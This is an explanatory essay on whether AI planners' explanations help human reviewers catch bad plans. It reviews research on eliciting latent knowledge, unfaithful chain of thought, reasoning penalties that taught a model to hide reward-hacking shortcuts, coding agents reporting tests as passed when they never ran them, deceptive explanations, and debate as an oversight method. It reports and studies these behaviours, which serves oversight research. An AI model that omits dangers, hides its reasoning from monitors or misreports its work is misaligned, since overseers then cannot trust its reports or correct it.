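A planner's stated probabilities can also depend on how carefully its past plans were reviewed. Suppose 90% of its approved plans have succeeded, partly because careful reviewers rejected the worst ones. The planner learns from this record and gives similar plans a 90% chance of success. If reviewers see that figure and check less carefully, they will approve more bad plans, and the success rate will fall below 90%. Reviewers need to know the chance of success for a plan that hasn't been reviewed yet, but the 90% figure comes from plans that had already passed a careful review.

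The organisation can partly solve this by carrying out a small random share of the plans that reviewers would otherwise reject. If it carries out one in twenty, it can count each result twenty times when it calculates the planner's score. This is reasonable for plans such as rearranging a delivery schedule, where a failure does little harm, but nobody should do it with a city's drinking water. For plans that dangerous, the organisation has to rely on small trials and on results from other places, so it will have the least evidence about how accurate the planner's probabilities are for the plans with the worst possible consequences.

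## Does the explanation say what the planner expects?

When nobody can safely test a forecast by carrying out the plan, the reviewer depends on the planner to report what it really expects. Suppose an AI planner had proposed the switch to chloramine with an explanation that didn't mention lead. The reviewer couldn't tell from the explanation whether the planner had failed to foresee the problem or had foreseen it and left it out. A planner that leaves out what it knows is much more dangerous to rely on.

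### What a reviewer can tell from the text

An explanation can fail because the planner is mistaken, gives reasons that aren't its real ones, leaves something out, or is trying to mislead.

| Failure | Example | What the reviewer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The planner expects the coating in the pipes to survive, and states this | The false claim, if the reviewer knows the chemistry or can run a test |
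| Unfaithful explanation | The planner chose chloramine because its instructions mentioned that the manager preferred it, but it cites only by-products | Usually nothing, since the cited reasons may be true |
| Omission | The planner expects lead to rise but describes only by-products | The gap, if the reviewer already has lead in mind |
| Deception | The planner expects lead to rise but states that it won't, to win approval | The false claim, but not the motive |

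These failures can overlap, since a planner can mislead by omission, as in the example where it mentioned route 2 but left out route 1. A careful reader can find false claims, contradictions and some gaps, but can't tell from the text alone what the planner believed. Finding that out requires other evidence, such as the planner's private reasoning, its answers when the facts change, or a record of what it did.

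Faithfulness matters most for claims that the reviewer mostly has to take on trust, such as "nothing else will get worse". An explanation can misstate why the planner chose a plan and still describe the plan's effects accurately. Most experiments on faithfulness examine the reasons a model gives for an answer, so they are only indirect evidence about whether planners report the effects they expect.

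### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how developers could train an AI system to report what it knows but people can't see. They imagined a SmartVault, a building whose AI operates complicated machinery to protect a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others might let a thief take it while the camera still shows a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, so the AI has information that people watching the video lack.

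The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do well on those cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's own representation of the situation into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video.

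The same thing could happen with tap water. Suppose a planner predicts lead readings at the taps that a utility samples, and developers train a reporter to answer whether the city's water is safe. (The cases are invented.)

| Case | Sampled taps | Rest of the city | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: well-treated water | Low lead | Low lead | Safe | Safe |
| Training: acidic water | High lead | High lead | Unsafe | Unsafe |
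| New plan: filters on the sampled taps only | Low lead | High lead | Unsafe | Safe |

If the reviewers don't know about the filters, the human simulator will give the answer they already believe. An explanation from such a reporter would add nothing to their judgement, although it would sound like independent confirmation.

Mistakes in the training data make this worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong. The human simulator's answers match all the labels, while the direct translator's differ on those 20, so training that rewards agreement favours the human simulator. If people made no mistakes, both would match every label, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would produce. More careful labelling therefore removes this advantage of the human simulator, but doesn't make training favour the direct translator.

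Rewarding a planner for accurate forecasts doesn't fully solve the problem either. Scoring forecasts against the sampled taps trains the planner to predict the results from those taps. Sampling more taps would help. Christiano and colleagues agree that extra sensors are sensible, but they don't want to depend on them when an AI is searching for plans that look good on every sensor.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later offered prizes for solutions. One strategy in its *ELK prize results* uses the fact that a human simulator has to contain a description of how people think. Developers could train another model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and treat success as a sign that the reporter is a human simulator. But a direct translator also needs to understand human concepts to translate into them, so the predictions might succeed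 for it too.

This is a thought experiment. Christiano and colleagues looked for any plausible case in which a training method fails, and they assumed a much tidier predictor than a real neural network. Their argument shows that honest answers to questions people can check don't guarantee honest answers to questions they can't. We can't infer from it how often real systems would behave like human simulators, and a real system may not have a definite belief to report on every question.

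### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provided the early experimental evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. After this training, the model's answers were no more likely to be correct, but people with limited time found them more convincing and approved more of the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues later found a similar effect in school mathematics, where raters caught fewer of a model's misleading wrong answers after it had undergone preference training.

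Neither result shows that a model knew the right answer and hid it, because a mistaken model can also learn to write more convincingly. The effect on the reviewer is much the same, but the developer needs to know whether the model is mistaken or hiding the answer, because a more knowledgeable model would make fewer mistakes but might still hide what it knows.

Approval could reward a planner for hiding something. Suppose a warning about lead would lower the chance of approval from 85% to 60%, and the planner gets one point per approval. Leaving the warning out then gains it 0.25 points on average. If auditors take away five points whenever they catch such an omission, leaving the warning out lowers the planner's average score once they catch more than 5% of cases. Even to reach that low rate, the auditors have to find out whether the planner expected lead levels to rise, because otherwise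 they can't distinguish a deliberate omission from a mistake.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

One source of evidence is chain of thought, the text that many language models write while working out an answer. To test whether this text is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint. For example, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes adding a sentence about which answer a Stanford professor favours. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, so the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

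Anthropic ran the best-known tests of this kind in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models. The least faithful model acknowledged the hints 39.7% of the time and the most faithful 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. So low faithfulness isn't inevitable. The exact figures are uncertain, though, because three methods of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

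A reviewer usually sees the finished explanation but not the reasoning behind it. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched both the reasoning and the explanation for words related to the hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
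| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of the cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the reasoning. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time, but when it was information they weren't supposed to have, such as a leaked answer key, they mentioned it only in the reasoning 62.7% of the time. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 visible answers.

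The word search was crude because it missed paraphrases and counted words such as "source" and "pattern", which could easily appear by chance in reasoning thousands of words long. The gap between reasoning and answers is probably real, but it may be smaller than measured.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a reasonable objection, since any short account of a complicated process leaves something out, and what it includes may still be accurate. But an incomplete account can leave a reviewer unaware of an important influence. If a planner favours chloramine because of a remark about the manager's preferences, a list of true facts about by-products won't reveal that.

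There is also evidence that models' explanations are informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports tests in which other AI models tried to predict a model's behavior with and without its explanations. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

An organisation could test a planner in a similar way. If the planner states that it chose chloramine to meet the new limits on by-products, the organisation can remove those limits from the problem and ask for a new plan. If the planner still proposes chloramine but gives a different reason, its original explanation was probably incomplete at best. This test doesn't require access to the planner's reasoning, but someone has to guess which facts to change.

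### When developers penalise the reasoning

Written reasoning is useful for oversight only if training doesn't teach the model to censor it. In October 2026, Google disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly.

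Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. The run used a penalty that could depend on the model's reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

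Suppose the signs in the solutions are a good measure of how many shortcuts the model took. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, there were then about 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have shown a drop of about 10%, when the actual number rose by about a quarter. Counting suspicious words would have been even more misleading.

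This was one small run, but it applies fairly directly to consequence explanations. If reviewers reject plans that come with warnings, and developers train the planner on those decisions, the planner may learn to write fewer warnings without proposing safer plans.

Developers also report that the reasoning of their newest models is harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google said Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of past models, but still legible and informative.

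Davies and Bearman say that monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on five conditions. Complex tasks have to require the model to reason in writing, the text has to be readable, and it has to reflect the model's actual computation. The monitor also has to catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than it could from the model's actions alone. Even perfectly readable text can therefore be unreliable evidence if the model did its important thinking elsewhere. Monitoring can still be valuable. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said that its monitor of written reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running.

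### Reports on finished coding work

After an agent has carried out a plan, people can compare its account of what it did with a log that it didn't write. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) did this in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The sessions included 355,942 actions, such as reading files, editing them and running commands.

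In the 5,115 sessions that had both a usable report and a log, the final report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. A language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it only had to name the types of action.

These figures mainly measure how short the reports are, and don't establish that agents hid anything important. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so even a completely honest report of that length could cover only about 7% of the log. Reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log in sessions where developers later changed the agent's code.

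The content of the claims is more worrying. One report stated that all tests had passed when the agent had searched the test files but never run them. Another announced a new request to merge code, but the log contained no command that would have created it. In a sample of 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, a human reader found support in the log for 36, while a language model classified 66 as supported. The sample deliberately covered harder cases, so these figures don't measure how often reports are false in general. They do suggest that an organisation should test a similar AI judge before relying on it to check reports.

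Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also examined whether reports resemble the agent's original plan more than what it did. They calculated the share of the report's steps that appeared in the plan in the same order, then subtracted the share that appeared in the log in the same order. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but does only the first two. If the agent reports doing all three, the plan contains all of the reported steps and the log contains two-thirds of them, so the score is one-third.

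Across 2,327 sessions, the median score was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But scores tended to be higher when the agent's actions departed further from the plan (a correlation of 0.55). In the sessions with the largest departures, the typical report was closer to the abandoned plan than to the log.

Part of this trend follows from how the score is calculated. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains everything that the report shares with the plan, and the score can't be positive. The score can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan. Even then it doesn't have to be, so the drift towards the plan in those sessions still needs an explanation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that their data can't establish whether it comes from training, a habit of summarising or something else. They also compared only six broad types of action,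 so a report could match the log on this measure and still describe the wrong edit.

An organisation that wants to know whether a planner's predictions came true should check logs and outside measurements, which are safer than the planner's own report. If the planner predicts that "all tests will pass" and then wrongly reports that they did, scoring the prediction against that report gives the planner credit for a success that never happened. Hossain and colleagues generated their consequence statements from an independent record for the same reason.

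### When an explanation supports a false claim

An explanation can make people more likely to believe a planner's false account. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 589 people. Participants rated how true a statement seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by the language model GPT-3. The verdict was sometimes wrong, and the explanation then defended the wrong verdict.

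| Change in belief, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of an explanation for it | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations increased the effect of the wrong verdicts by more than 40%. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking weren't measurably more resistant.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty or emotional content could be the reason. It may also be that people who already lean towards the truth have less room to change their ratings when an honest explanation agrees with them. Comparing wrong verdicts with and without explanations gives better evidence, because the AI was pushing people in the same wrong direction in both cases.

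GPT-3 is far weaker than the systems people use now. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results measure changes in opinion and behaviour, not whether people can distinguish good plans from bad ones. But they make it hard to argue that experience in argument is enough to protect a reviewer. If a planner can persuade people this well, a reviewer being persuaded by its explanation is weak evidence that the plan is good.

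Danry and colleagues did find that people considered deceptive explanations less credible when the logic was invalid, meaning that the stated reasons wouldn't support the conclusion even if they were true. A reviewer can look for this flaw in the text without knowing what the planner believes. But checking the logic won't catch a valid argument from a false premise, such as "the old pipes have no lead in them, so the new disinfectant can't release any". To reject that argument, the reviewer has to know that the pipes contain lead or hear it from someone else.

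## Does showing the case against a plan help?

If a planner's explanation relies on the false claim that a city's old pipes contain no lead, a reviewer who doesn't know better needs someone to correct it. An organisation could have the planner or a second AI system write a case against each plan, and show it to reviewers alongside the case for the plan. This would help if the objections to bad plans were usually stronger than the objections to good ones. But a capable system may be able to write a plausible objection to anything, in which case reviewers would become more cautious but no better at telling good plans from bad.

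### Arguments on both sides of an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared one-sided and two-sided explanations on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about the problems but mostly couldn't solve them. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

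Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's written reasoning (its reasoning trace), and a third saw a summary of it. For the other two groups, a second model wrote explanations. One of them read up to 250 words on why the answer was correct. The other read up to 250 words on why it might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not be.

| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Discrimination | Accuracy |
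|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 45.8% | 6 points | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 46.0% | 21 points | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 49.0% | 15 points | 56.2% |
| Case for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 16 points | 58.3% |
| Cases for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 21 points | 60.4% |

One-sided explanations raised acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0% and accuracy from 53.8% to 58.3%. Two-sided explanations did not change acceptance but raised accuracy to 60.4%. Reasoning traces led to the same accuracy, but people who read them accepted more of the right answers and more of the wrong ones.

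Palod and colleagues' figures show that reasoning traces, one-sided explanations and two-sided explanations all made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper concludes that only two-sided explanations did, and calls the other two "persuasive but not informative". But one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4, so the gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 6 points to 16. Reasoning traces widened this gap as much as two-sided explanations did. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest with no explanation (47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 40.9% for two-sided ones).

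The study has too few judgements to rank the groups with much confidence. With about 200 judgements per group, the 95% interval for a difference in accuracy extends roughly 10 points either way, and the largest difference in the table is under 7 points. The paper's main text reports no significance tests. People accepted wrong answers 11 percentage points less often with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, which is promising, but the interval runs from about 25 points less often to 3 points more often. These intervals are rough and probably too narrow, because they treat all judgements as independent.

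If the rates in the table are close to the truth, which kind of explanation is better depends on how many answers are right and how much harm mistakes do. When 80% of answers are right, people would judge 68% of answers correctly with one-sided explanations and 65% with two-sided ones. When only 20% are right, they would judge 48% correctly with one-sided explanations and 56% with two-sided ones. If accepting a wrong answer loses five times what accepting a right one gains, two-sided explanations are better even when 80% of answers are right. Counting the gain from accepting one right answer as one unit, their net gain would be about 73 units per 1,000 answers, compared with 12 for one-sided explanations.

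A published example suggests that the case against a plan would be better if its objections were specific to that plan. In the example, a model argued against a correct answer to a calculus problem by listing mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting a factor of a half. The model had to argue against every answer, whether or not it found anything wrong, and it could have written much the same about a wrong answer. The equivalent objection to chloramine would be "the chemistry may be more complicated than expected", which is true in every city. "Nobody has tested this water on the city's old lead pipes" is a better objection because it doesn't apply everywhere.

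People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. In 83% of cases, people said a one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72% for two-sided explanations. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they were right less often when they found it helpful (56% of the time, compared with 67%).

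Two earlier experiments found a similar trade-off. In the fact-checking study *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), two-sided explanations made people more accurate when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73% when it was right. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants could question an AI whose answers were right 75% of the time, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the rest, which isn't a significant improvement. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. But the probabilities given by people who read them were less accurate overall.

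### A planner that argues for its own plan

The closest experiment to a planner defending its plan is consultancy, in which one AI argues to a judge for an assigned answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats any person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer as a judge in consultancy. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, so comparing debate with consultancy shows the effect of adding an opponent.

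*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the comparison between debate and consultancy, using questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as judges and arguers. The arguers had the story and could reveal short quotations from it. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no advantage, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

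In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested more capable AI debaters on the same kind of question and found a clear advantage for debate. They also made the AIs more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This made AI judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. If the same is true of plans, a planner that argues alone will become harder to review as it gets better at arguing.

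Later studies used factual claims that people may already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Their results imply that judges accepted the consultant's position 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific topics, using Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

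| Study and judges | Accuracy before or without arguments | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people judging people | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, people judging GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, people judging AI | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judging AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people judging AI | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
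| Carro and colleagues, people judging AI | 51% for consultancy, 41% for debate | 49% | 58% |

In the last row, debate significantly improved on people's initial beliefs. But the debate group started lower, and with roughly 80 to 90 people in each group, its final lead of 9 points over the consultancy group could be due to chance. An accuracy of 58% is also not much better than guessing. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. For important plans, an organisation might therefore get more from a debate by showing it to several reviewers and combining their votes.

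Consultancy may be too harsh a model of a planner, because researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, while a planner normally defends the plan it prefers. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let the consultant defend the answer it preferred on nine tasks, using AI judges that were mostly weaker than the consultant. The consultant's preferred answer was right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task, but the judges were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judges caught far more of the wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones.

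### Critics that can agree

A debater has to attack the other answer even when it is right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer, which is closer to how an organisation would want to use a critic. They tested five pairs of AI models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and criticised it, and the weaker model judged.

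In three of the five pairs, adding the critic made the judge accept wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often, with little change in how often it rejected right ones. The other two pairs showed no benefit. The critic there was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

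The critic in these experiments was the same model as the proposer, so a model can find mistakes in its own work. But a critic that shares the planner's world model also shares its gaps. It might reveal a danger the planner knew about and left out, but if the planner had never considered lead pipes, the critic probably wouldn't have either. A critic with different training or access to other records would be more useful for finding dangers the planner hadn't considered.

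Organisations that use AI reviewers should first test them with debates, because the effect of debates varies between models. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

A critic can also help keep a reviewer from being fooled when developers use the reviewer's decisions to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding its reward. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers past the judge, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's peak accuracy was slightly higher (74.7% versus 72.6%). But the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words,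 because in early runs without a limit the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. A plan critic trained this way could end up getting every plan rejected.

### No passage says what will happen

Debate has produced its best results on questions about stories. The story determines the right answer, and the judge lacks only the text. Both debaters have read it, and a program confirms that their quotations are genuine, so a debater with the wrong answer will struggle to find quotations that support it. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence like this. Without it, a debater could invent evidence for its answer.

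Debaters can't quote a passage that states what a plan will do. In a debate about chloramine in 2000, one side could have quoted EPA's account of a utility where by-products fell, and the other could have quoted EPA's warning that a change of disinfectant may affect lead. Both quotations would have been genuine, but neither would have established what would happen in Washington's pipes. Each side would have had to supply a causal story, and people tend to find a hypothetical outcome more likely after explaining or imagining it, whether it is a success or a failure.

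In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone on tasks where the judges could see everything the debaters saw. Much of debate's benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from showing judges passages from a text they couldn't otherwise read.

Debates about plans could still be worthwhile, because a reviewer who is unsure what will happen can often ask for a trial, while the judges in these experiments had to choose one of two answers. One genuine quotation about lead would have been a good reason to ask for one. Critics are also in a good position to challenge the claim that nothing else will get worse, since one credible counterexample is enough to cast doubt on it.

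### Arguments too long to check

Sometimes a critic knows that a conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake in the argument for it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that a dishonest debater can cause this problem by breaking an easy question into many hard ones.

Suppose a planner gives a 100-step argument that the city's pipes won't release lead, and one step is false. The critic knows that lead rose in a very similar city, but every step looks plausible. If the critic has to name the false step, it has a 1% chance of guessing correctly. The reviewer can't reject every argument of this length, because an honest planner's argument about corrosion might also need 100 steps.

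In prover-estimator debate, the prover (here the planner) breaks its argument into steps. The estimator (here the critic) gives each step a probability of being true and doesn't have to name the faulty one. The prover can then choose a step and argue that the critic's estimate is too high or too low. In the example, the critic could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 37%, so the critic can cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw.

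If each step had a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 90% chance of holding. The verdict therefore depends on differences of less than one percentage point per step, which few reviewers could judge.

A simpler remedy is to limit the length of the argument and require the planner to base it on a few checkable claims. Like Drexler's rule of rejecting poorly explained plans, this will exclude some good plans. Michael and colleagues hope that judges who can't follow an argument will at least remain unsure, but their own judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident after a debate between people.

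### Judging before seeing the AI's view

Besides adding a critic, an organisation can change the order in which reviewers read and decide. For example, it can ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a technique that deliberately slows people down. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) cites earlier evidence that such techniques reduce overreliance on AI.

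Making a judgement first doesn't stop people from abandoning it. All participants in Recchia and colleagues' study guessed first, and the average probability they gave to the AI's answer rose from about 53% to 81% after they talked to the AI. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment also made their own diagnoses first, and explanations of wrong advice still misled them. Neither study included a group that skipped the first judgement, so we can't tell how much judging first helped.

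First judgements also take time, and they may be unreliable when the reviewer knows little about the subject. The guesses in Recchia and colleagues' study were right 55% of the time on questions with two options. Reviewers of plans might do better to list the dangers they expect before reading the planner's explanation. They could then check whether the explanation left any out, and would be less likely to consider only the dangers it mentioned.

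In Tim Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI" (2023), the AI goes further and withholds its recommendation. The person suggests possible answers, and the AI provides evidence for and against each one. This keeps the person involved in the reasoning, but it is slower and gives up some of the benefit of an AI that is usually right. It also depends on the person to think of the right possibilities, so a reviewer who had never considered lead wouldn't ask for evidence about it. For planning, a separate system could present the evidence for and against several plans without ranking them, much as the AI critics do in Drexler's model.

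Srinivasan and Thomason varied the explanation according to how much each person trusted the AI. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, with 30 cases each. For each case, participants made a decision, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

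The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance (accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones) by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses also made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but didn't stop them from rejecting right ones.

The method requires knowing how much the reviewer trusts the planner at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason had to ask participants after every case, because their attempts to infer trust from behaviour weren't accurate enough. Participants could also adjust their trust each time they learned the correct answer, but a reviewer of plans may wait months for results. In the meantime, the reviewer's trust may depend mostly on how well the planner writes. An organisation that can't measure trust could show the case against a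 plan whenever approving a bad one would be especially harmful.
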